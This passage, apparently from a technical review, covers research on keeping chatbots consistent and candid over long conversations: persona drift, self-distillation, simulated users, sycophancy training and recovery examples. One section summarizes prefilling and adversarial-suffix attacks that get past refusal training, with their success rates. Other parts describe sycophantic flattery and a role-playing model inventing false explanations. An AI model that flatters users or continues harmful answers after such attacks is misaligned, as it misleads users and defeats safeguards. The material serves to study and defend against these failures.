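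The software experiments had no safeguard against this. In the handover method, the expert received the student's history in its own format, with no sign that another model had written it. For character training, a developer could tell the expert that someone else wrote the earlier replies, give it a written description of the desired disposition, and ask it to look for anything that should be retracted. The developer would remove these instructions before training so that the assistant learns to respond to the history alone.

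Longer corrections also need someone to play the user. A code repository responds to a command the same way whoever types it, but a café owner may argue with the expert's correction. A single expert reply can show the assistant how to take back its congratulations, but showing it how to stand by the correction when the owner objects takes several turns and realistic objections.

Corrections can also change the assistant's voice abruptly. If turns from a chatty assistant are mixed with turns from an expert who writes measured paragraphs, the user might react to the change in style more than to the advice. Similarly, in robotics, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between a robot's policy and its expert can make the robot oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections.

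Repeating the rounds should reduce the contrast, because each new student writes more like the expert. The expert could also edit the assistant's draft instead of writing a new reply, changing only what a candid adviser would change. This would preserve the assistant's voice, but reading the flattering draft first could influence the expert too.

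## Does training on its own conversations help a model stay in character?

Training on its own conversations seems to help a model stay in character, at least for fictional roles. In one comparison, a model trained this way lost about a quarter as much consistency between 10 and 60 turns as one trained by ordinary fine-tuning. There is less evidence about an assistant's own dispositions, such as candor. The method also needs a simulated user, and a poor one can make the assistant worse.

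### Rewarding consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the simulated user instead of the assistant. Developers use simulated users to train and test chatbots, but the simulated users often lose their assigned personality. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single turn.

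Their main measure is prompt-to-line consistency, which compares each reply $r_t$ with the written description $P$ of the person:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $J$ is 1 if a judge model labels the reply consistent with the description, and 0 if not. Line-to-line consistency is measured by comparing each reply with the speaker's own earlier replies. A third measure is based on the speaker's answers to multiple-choice questions about its background, given during the conversation.

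Before training, two of the models matched their descriptions less as conversations got longer, but they also contradicted themselves less. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that replies which depart from the description tend to agree with one another. In one of their examples, Ethan's description has him growing up in Wisconsin and working at a brewery, but he tells his partner that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. She asks about a memorable rescue, and he describes climbing down a cliff to reach an injured hiker. Errors could compound through the other speaker in this way, since his first error led her to ask a question that invited the second.

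They then used the judge's verdict on each reply as the reward in reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model held whole conversations as a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient, and training made it more likely to give replies that fitted the description. Consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. From the untrained model's scores of 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66, these gains would bring consistency to about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Supervised fine-tuning worked well in short conversations but less well in longer ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed consistent for up to 60 lines.

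Abdulhai and colleagues also tried KTO, which trains a model on recorded replies labeled as good or bad. KTO and reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same judge, but KTO used recorded conversations while reinforcement learning used the model's own. KTO's scores were lower and more variable, which suggests that training on the model's own conversations helped, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

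The judge agreed with human raters about 77–80% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other about 69–73% of the time. But some of its verdicts are strange. In one example, a patient with severe imposter syndrome says that one wrong move could bring everything crashing down, and the judge marks this as inconsistent because the description mentions self-doubt, not fear of failure. A model trained on this verdict would learn to avoid something such a patient would naturally say.

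For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge also reads each reply without the conversation around it. It can still tell whether Ethan comes from Wisconsin, but not whether an assistant is candid. For example, a candid adviser could say "Congratulations, what a fantastic first month!" if the café made money, but the judge would need the earlier conversation to see that the owner forgot to subtract the rent.

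### One model as teacher and student

On-policy distillation normally needs a separate expert model, the teacher, to score the student's text. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a profile of about 2,000 tokens covering a fictional character's identity, personality, knowledge, style and history, while the student gets a summary of about 100 tokens.

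This works because the model already plays a character better when given a longer profile. Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.2 out of 100 for consistency when given the full profile and 58.1 when given the summary. The gap was 28.5 points for knowledge but only 5.2 for identity.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student plays the character, using the summary, in a conversation with another model. These conversations last 20 turns at first and 40 turns later.
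2. GPT-5.1 checks the conversations and rejects those in which the student is badly out of character. About 72% pass.
3. The teacher reads the same conversation with the full profile and gives its own probabilities for each token in the student's replies.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss in the last step changes with the teacher's confidence. At token $k$ it is

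$$(1-\alpha_k)\,D_{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) + \alpha_k\, D_{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, and $\alpha_k$ is near 0 when the teacher is confident and near 1 when it is unsure. When Sherlock Holmes is about to use a catchphrase, the first term pushes the student to concentrate on the teacher's preferred words. In a greeting, the second term preserves a wider range of wording. Xu and colleagues also add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on written dialogues, without which the model's writing became repetitive.

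The teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's. When Xu and colleagues used the current student as the teacher instead, the average score on CharacterBench, a role-playing test graded from 1 to 5, fell from 3.51 to 3.26.

The table shows how consistency with the character changed as conversations got longer. In testing, every model saw only the summary.

| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns | Fall |
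|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

A fourth model learned from a 72-billion-parameter teacher without generating its own training conversations. Its consistency fell by 16.5 points, more than that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, although the two had been similar at 10 turns.

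If we read these scores as the percentage of replies that fit the character, the fine-tuned model gives 1.8 bad replies in 10 turns and 24 in 60, about 13 times as many. With self-distillation, the number grows about ninefold. A constant error rate would multiply it by 6, and quadratic growth, the worst case, would multiply it by 36. The error rate therefore rose in longer conversations under both methods, but by much less than in the worst case.

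Some of this growth may come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues trained another version in which the student could still see the character's history during training, so it had less need to memorize that history. This version scored 0.3 points lower than the full method at 10 turns and 3.5 points lower at 60. It also invented contradictory details about the character's past in 23% of the 60-turn dialogues, versus 8% for the full method. Long conversations apparently involve more questions about a character's past, so consistency can fall even if earlier errors have no effect on later ones.

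Beyond 60 turns, all the methods got worse faster. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much text the models can handle.

### How much of the gain comes from the student's own conversations?

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Replacing the student's own conversations with off-policy ones lowered the CharacterBench score from 3.51 to 3.29, the largest fall in their main set of six variations. The others lowered it by 0.04–0.14. This is good evidence that the student's own conversations helped. But Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test at different conversation lengths, so we can't tell how much of the slower decline over 60 turns comes from those conversations.

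The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less fair than it looks. The fine-tuned model learned from dialogues accompanied by the full profile, but took the test with only the summary. Self-distillation gave the student practice with the summary. The ranking on CharacterBench reverses when the models get the full profile in testing:

| Training | Score with the summary | Score with the full profile |
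|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 3.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.00 | 4.23 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 4.35 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 3.51 | 4.08 |

Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning to manage with less information. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune a model on dialogues paired with the summary and test it at 60 turns.

Most of the scores come from AI judges, and each figure comes from a single training run. GPT-5.1 both filtered the training conversations and graded many of the results, which could favor the new method. This bias is probably small, since replacing GPT-5.1 with a simple classifier as the filter only lowered the CharacterBench score from 3.51 to 3.48. Human raters also preferred self-distillation in 63% of comparisons and fine-tuning in 19%, but they read only five-turn dialogues, so their ratings can't confirm the results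 for long ones.

Xu and colleagues suggest that long practice conversations teach the model to recover from minor drift, though they did not measure recovery directly. Their filter removes many of the conversations that would teach recovery from major drift, because very bad replies may make the teacher's predictions unreliable. The café assistant would therefore practice recovering from a slightly overenthusiastic reply, but rarely from a long run of flattery.

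Playing Holmes also differs from being candid. A convincing Holmes has to know about tobacco ash and speak in a distinctive way, and a long profile helps with both. A long description of candor might add much less, because candor involves few facts to memorize. Good acting can also conflict with honesty. When asked about a chemical reaction that was not in the profile, the model playing Holmes sometimes made up a detailed and incorrect explanation, whereas a candid assistant would say that it didn't know.

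We can also learn little about single-turn examples from these results. The fine-tuned model lost 22 points even though it was trained on dialogues, so a lack of second turns in its training data cannot explain the decline. A model trained only on single exchanges might do worse, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

### Preference training on old conversations

The mismatch between recorded histories and a chatbot's own also affects preference training, as Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

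The REFUEL method has the model talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. At that turn, the model writes two different replies and continues the conversation from each one to the end. Training then uses the difference in reward between the two complete conversations to adjust how likely the model is to give each reply. A closely related method does the same but starts from recorded conversation histories.

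GPT-4 compared both trained models with the original one. The model trained on recorded histories won 58.3% of comparisons on the first turn and 54.6% on the fifth. After one round of training, REFUEL's win rate rose from 54.6% on the first turn to 59.4% on the fifth. With 500 test conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparisons measured general reply quality, not whether the models stayed in character. The same Llama model also played the user in both training and testing, so the results do not show what happens when users behave differently.

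### Who plays the user?

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on two kinds of mismatch, one from training on histories that another policy produced and one from simulated users responding differently from real ones.

For the second kind, let $\delta_i$ be the distance between the simulated and the real user's responses at turn $i$. This is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible responses, averaged over real conversations. If $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, $H$ the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per turn, then

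$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users. The factor $H-i$ appears because an unrealistic response at turn $i$ can affect every turn that follows. With $\delta_i$ at 0.02 on each of 40 turns and a maximum reward of one point, the bound is 16.4 points.

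The bound for the first kind has the same form, with $\delta_i$ replaced by $\varepsilon_i$, the distance between the trained assistant's replies and those of the policy that produced the recorded conversations. A large $\varepsilon_i$ is not necessarily bad, because training is supposed to change the assistant. The theorem limits how much the total reward can change, and the change may be an improvement.

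Wang and colleagues emphasize that both bounds grow with the square of the length. But in their experiments, the assistant received a reward only for the final result. In that case the bounds grow in proportion to the length, as with the bound for cloning.

The researchers trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to tutor a simulated student through difficult mathematics problems and to help a simulated user edit a document, in conversations of up to seven rounds. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in the final test. The table shows averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The editing score, BLEU, measures how closely the finished text matches the wording of a reference document.

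| Training | Simulated user in training | Mathematics accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | Qwen3-235B, in recorded conversations | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interaction, uncalibrated user | Qwen2.5 7B, with instructions only | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Interaction, calibrated user | Qwen2.5 7B, trained to imitate Qwen3-235B | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

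The fixed histories contained the right user's words but not the model's own earlier replies. Training through interaction with the uncalibrated user included those replies, but this user behaved differently from the one in the test. The tradeoff seems to have been worthwhile in mathematics, but it left the model worse at editing than before training.

The harm in editing is the clearest result, since a fall of 7.7 points is much larger than the variation between runs. The further gain from calibration in mathematics is only 2.2 points and could be due to chance.

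Wang and colleagues blame the uncalibrated user's sycophancy. They report that these users accept wrong answers and reveal parts of the correct answer too early. In the editing task, a user who reveals the reference text lets the assistant earn a high reward without learning to ask what the user wants. The assistant then does badly with a user who reveals less.

Qwen3-235B played the user both in the conversations Wang and colleagues used for calibration and in the final test. Calibration therefore made the training user more like the test user rather than more like a person, although they describe it as bringing the simulator closer to human behavior. The experiment supports the theory that a smaller $\delta_i$ improves results, but we can't conclude from it that the assistant would do better with real people.

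The calibrated user is also a behavior clone, so it is subject to covariate shift. It learned from conversations with the original Gemma model. As Gemma improves, its replies become less like those in the simulated user's training data, and the simulated user may become less realistic. A developer could collect new user data after each round of training, much as DAgger collects new expert data.

A simulated café owner could give the assistant poor practice in several ways. If the owner thanks the assistant for every correction, the assistant never practices standing by one. If the owner argues about everything, the assistant might learn that corrections are pointless, or might stop conceding when the owner is right. An owner who is hurt in one message and cheerful in the next would give it little practice with long disagreements. Training simulated users to keep their personalities, as Abdulhai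 and colleagues did, could help with the last problem.

### Training calm

The closest evidence about an assistant's own disposition is about whether it stays calm. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave chatbots impossible number puzzles and had the user reject every answer. A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. In a separate test with ordinary questions from users, no model scored 5 or more before the third turn, so testing only first replies would have missed the problem.

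To create better examples, Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and added reassurance to each user message. They kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, then removed the reassurance. They paired these calm replies with 280 replies from Gemma that were more frustrated, and trained it to prefer the calm version. The share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement held across conversation lengths.

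This resembles self-distillation, because the model with extra instructions acts as a teacher for the model without them. Here it worked with very few examples, and it worked better than the instructions themselves, which still left 10.5% of replies scoring 5 or above. However, the before-and-after figures can't show whether it mattered that Gemma had written the replies, or whether frustration in its earlier replies led to more in later ones. The user rejected every answer, so each rejection could have added to the frustration.

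Training a model to stay calm this way is probably easier than training it to stay candid, because a judge can recognize a frustrated outburst from the words alone but needs to know about the rent to recognize flattery about profit.

### Toward candor over many turns

Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy. Their reward separates giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence. An assistant that never changed its mind would resist all pressure, but it would also ignore a café owner who explained that a relative was lending the premises for free. The training reduced sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points when the user suggested an answer in advance, even though the training data did not contain that kind of pressure. This kind of pressure is much simpler than a 40-turn conversation with a hopeful café owner.

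A method for following users who change their minds might be easier to adapt to single-turn candor. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), the student answers at the end of a conversation that includes its own earlier replies, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads an equivalent request in a single message. Training masks the earlier replies and brings the student's probabilities for the final answer closer to the teacher's.

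A developer could use the same approach to train a model to be as candid in later replies as in its first. The teacher would read a single message setting out the café's takings and costs, while the student read the whole conversation. If the teacher responds candidly to the figures, the student could learn to do the same at turn 30. But the single message would leave out the assistant's earlier congratulations, so the developer would have to mention them for the teacher to show how to take them back.

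Giving the teacher too much information can also do harm. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt can make a software agent perform worse than it did before training. The teacher then tends to copy the attempt instead of making the right decision at the current turn. To train candor, a short note such as "the user has not subtracted the rent" may therefore work better than an example of a good conversation about the café.

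The choice of conversation partner also matters. Maiya and colleagues generated their self-conversations by swapping the user and assistant roles before each reply, so that the model always wrote as the assistant. They left half of the conversations open-ended and invited the model to reflect on itself in the other half. Two candid copies of a model might converse very well, but neither is likely to sulk or insist that takings are profit, as a user might.

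*SPINE* (2026) tests sycophancy with a more demanding partner, in conversations of up to 25 turns where each challenge is written in response to the model's last reply. A developer could use similar conversations to compare two versions of the café assistant, one trained on its own conversations and the other on the same number of recorded ones. Both should be trained with the same expert and simulated users, so that a difference in how quickly candor declines would come from whose replies were in the history.

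## What can be done without a teacher in the loop?

A developer with written examples but no expert to query during training can still change what the examples show. Flawless demonstrations don't show the model how to recover from a mistake, so the main remedy is to include mistakes and their corrections.

### Putting mistakes into demonstrations

Pomerleau's software added the mistakes by shifting the camera images while a person drove normally. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that also rotated the images. The software made 14 more images from each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for.

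These images couldn't fill every gap in the data. On a poorly defined dirt road, one network learned to rely on a ditch to its right, and it swerved from side to side when it drove the other way. Shifting an image moves the ditch a little but leaves it on the right. Artificial mistakes add only the kinds of variety the developer has thought of.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added random disturbances to an expert's commands while the expert controlled a robot, so the demonstrations showed the robot straying and the expert bringing it back. The student was trained on the commands the expert intended, without the disturbances, so it learned to recover from mistakes without learning to imitate them.

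Laskey and colleagues match the disturbances to the student's own errors. They train a first student on a few demonstrations, compare its choices with the expert's, and disturb later demonstrations by a similar amount. If there is a fixed list of actions, the best-fitting rate of random replacement is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

where $D$ is the number of steps, out of $T$, on which the student disagrees with the expert. They can also scale this estimate up if they expect the final student to make larger errors.

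In one test, four people taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard, with 40 demonstrations per method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary cloning and 79% with disturbances scaled up threefold. Success fell to 72% with a sixfold increase, perhaps because people found the stronger disturbances hard to handle. In simulated walking tasks, matched disturbances worked about as well as DAgger, but unmatched ones did poorly. The method doesn't help if the student can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

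If a café assistant has a 1% slip rate, this method, applied literally, would replace one in every hundred of the author's replies with a bad one. A 40-turn conversation would contain 0.4 planted slips on average, so authors would probably want to plant many more.

### Starting from a bad reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap within single replies. Safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a chatbot's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, reliably refused harmful requests, usually starting with "I cannot" or "I apologize". But when the researchers started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. People who write example refusals don't start by complying, so their examples never show a refusal after a harmful start.

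Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 safety recovery examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, training started from the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and switched abruptly to the refusal. The other half of the time, the refusal came immediately. Training minimized

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')]$$

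where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. These tokens are input only, so the loss covers the repair and not the mistake. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, which discourages changes elsewhere. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

The table shows how often attacks produced harmful answers to a set of 330 requests.

| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
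|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Trying many random-sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Adding text optimized to break the safeguards | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The defense worked best against attacks that closely resembled the training examples. Attackers who could fine-tune the model could still make it harmful.

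Later work kept the flawed beginnings but trained models with reinforcement learning instead of on written refusals. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts a model partway through flawed reasoning written by other models. The reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, so the model can't succeed by always refusing. The model's learned ability to recover carried over to ordinary use, where nobody supplies a flawed beginning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such beginnings in half its training data and scores the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

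Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed beginnings from other sources miss the student's own errors, which change as it learns. In their method, a monitor finds where the student's reasoning turns unsafe. Training then restarts the student from that point and rewards a safe final answer. This made models more robust, especially against unfamiliar attacks. The method needs no expert to write replies, but it needs an automatic judge of safety, and candor is harder to judge automatically than safety.

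### A recovery example about a lease

A recovery example that teaches candor can start from a whole bad reply. Suppose the user writes, "I've found the perfect place for my café. The rent is €3,500 a month and I make €2 on each coffee after ingredients, so 60 coffees a day covers it." The author then inserts this assistant reply, "What a brilliant plan! You've clearly done your homework, and 60 coffees a day is very achievable." The user answers, "Thanks! I'm signing the lease on Friday. Can you help me write to the landlord?"

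The author then writes the repair:

"I can help with that, but I'd hold off on signing for now. I praised your plan before checking the numbers. Sixty coffees a day brings in about €3,600 a month, which leaves only €100 after rent for wages, electricity and everything else. If you pay one person €2,400 a month, you'd need to sell about 100 coffees a day to cover just the rent and that wage. Shall we list the other costs? I can also draft a message asking the landlord for another week."

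Only the repair counts toward the loss. It explains what was wrong with the earlier praise, gives the missing calculation and still helps with the letter. A shorter example could put the correction partway through the first reply: "What a brilliant plan! Actually, let me check the numbers before I say that."

Each recovery example also needs a matching example in which the praise was deserved. For instance, the user might expect to sell 200 coffees a day and have included every cost, so the second reply should just help with the letter. Without these matching examples, the assistant could learn to retract whatever it said last.

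### Could repairs teach the mistake?

A model trained on examples of corrected mistakes might learn to make the mistake first. Masking the planted praise from the loss, as in the software-agent experiments, avoids directly training the model to repeat it. But the model might still learn from the examples to behave like an assistant that flatters and then apologizes.

In the two-state chain, a higher slip rate can cancel the benefit of better recovery. With a slip rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the assistant gives an average of 2.9 out-of-character replies in 40 turns. If training raises the recovery rate to 50% but also raises the slip rate to 4%, the average is still 2.9. Developers should therefore measure the two rates separately, and include first replies when measuring the slip rate, where there is no earlier slip to repair.

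In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on mathematical errors learn to make them. They pre-trained models on artificial problems whose solutions contained wrong steps followed immediately by corrections. Even when about half the steps had an inserted error, the models rarely made errors in their own solutions, and masking the errors in training was unnecessary. The models also solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

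This result may not carry over to flattery. A solution can go wrong in many ways, so no single wrong step has to become the most likely continuation. Flattery is much more uniform, since "What a brilliant plan!" could follow almost any business idea, and training on it without masking could make it a common opening.

Ye and colleagues also found that the timing of the training matters. For a model already pre-trained on error-free solutions, fine-tuning that changes few parameters did not significantly improve accuracy, even with plenty of corrections. Updating all the parameters worked if there was enough data. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 examples, but their model could already refuse and only had to learn to do so later in a reply, whereas an assistant that retracts praise first has to detect that the praise was wrong.

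### Writing longer conversations

Authors can extend these examples by continuing past the repair. The café owner might thank the assistant, insist that the numbers are fine, or explain that a relative will work for free. The assistant should revise its position only in the last case. Authors should also vary when the slip occurs and how serious it is, and include long conversations without one. A small set might help a lot, since 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's ability to follow instructions over several turns, though that experiment didn't measure character.

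Writing many such conversations by hand is slow. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) generates conversations between two models, one of which plays a person with a fixed character. Software randomly picks the person's age, occupation, location, concern, emotional state and manner of speaking. One model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another turns each remaining combination into a description of the person. A separate model ends the conversation when it reaches a natural close.

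Two models in conversation can confuse their roles. In one example, a client asks for help with financial planning, then in its next message asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Luo and Laban call this echoing. They prevent it by storing who said what and labeling the history separately for each model, so that each sees its own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner". Human readers found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. An automatic judge still flagged echoing in 3–24% of the conversations with new labels, so filtering by judge alone would have discarded good data.

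To check for drift, Luo and Laban ask the client model three questions before the conversation and again as it proceeds. The questions cover its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. Each check is a separate call that includes the history so far, and the answers never enter the conversation. If $A_0$ and $A_t$ are the answers before the conversation and at turn $t$, and $E$ converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the drift is

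$$1 - \cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))$$

It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. The new labels reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, and the reduction was statistically significant in eight of nine comparisons.

These questions ask the model to describe itself, and its description may not match its behavior. An assistant could say it values honesty and still not mention the rent. A better check for candor would be to insert a new business mistake in the separate call and see whether the assistant points it out.

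SPASM is most useful for generating the user's side, because it can supply many café owners who stay in character. The assistant's side still needs candid replies, and the histories will still differ from the student's own. For example, an author tends to write obvious flattery, while the student might discuss ovens at length and never mention the rent. A developer could collect the student's own mistakes by letting it talk to simulated users. But if the author then writes repairs for those transcripts, the author is acting as the expert in a slow version of DAgger.

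### Reminders during the conversation

Reminding a chatbot of its rules during a conversation can reduce drift without changing what it learned. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, a small model had begun to exceed a word limit, and restating the rules at turn 4 brought it back immediately.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared types of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

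Some reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24, and others came only when the rating had moved about four points from its first value. The short reminder told the model to remember its persona, while the full one repeated the whole description. For the specific instruction, another model compared recent ratings with the first ones and wrote advice about what to change. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating.

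| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

No method eliminated drift. Even with specific instructions, the rating fell by 7.7 points, partly because the character had faded before the first reminder. Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage over giving reminders at fixed times, and usually led to more of them. For the student with moderate symptoms, the short reminder had no statistically significant effect.

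The benefit also faded quickly, and the model could see each reminder for only one reply. When reminders gave the full description at fixed times, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the steep early decline. The last rating with fixed-time reminders came just after a reminder, so it may overstate how well the model was staying in character.

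The specific instruction had the largest effect, but it required a monitor and repeated ratings. The corrections and the evaluation used the same 18 symptoms, so the instructions may have partly given the model the judges' criteria. Leins and colleagues also didn't test whether an unrelated message would have helped. *ContextEcho* (2026) included such a control in long coding sessions. A reminder of about 78 tokens, with a statement of the assistant's identity and an example of the required format, improved compliance with other formats by 8.1 percentage points. A similar message that didn't mention identity worked just as well.

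Reminding the café assistant to "remember to be candid" would be easy but might not help it notice the missing rent. A specific reminder, such as "You haven't checked whether the plan covers wages", would probably work better, but a monitor would have to spot the problem first. Activation capping also works at run time, but it needs access to the model's internal state.

Developers can also use reminders to create training data and then remove the reminders before training, as Soligo and colleagues did with the reassurance that kept Gemma calm.
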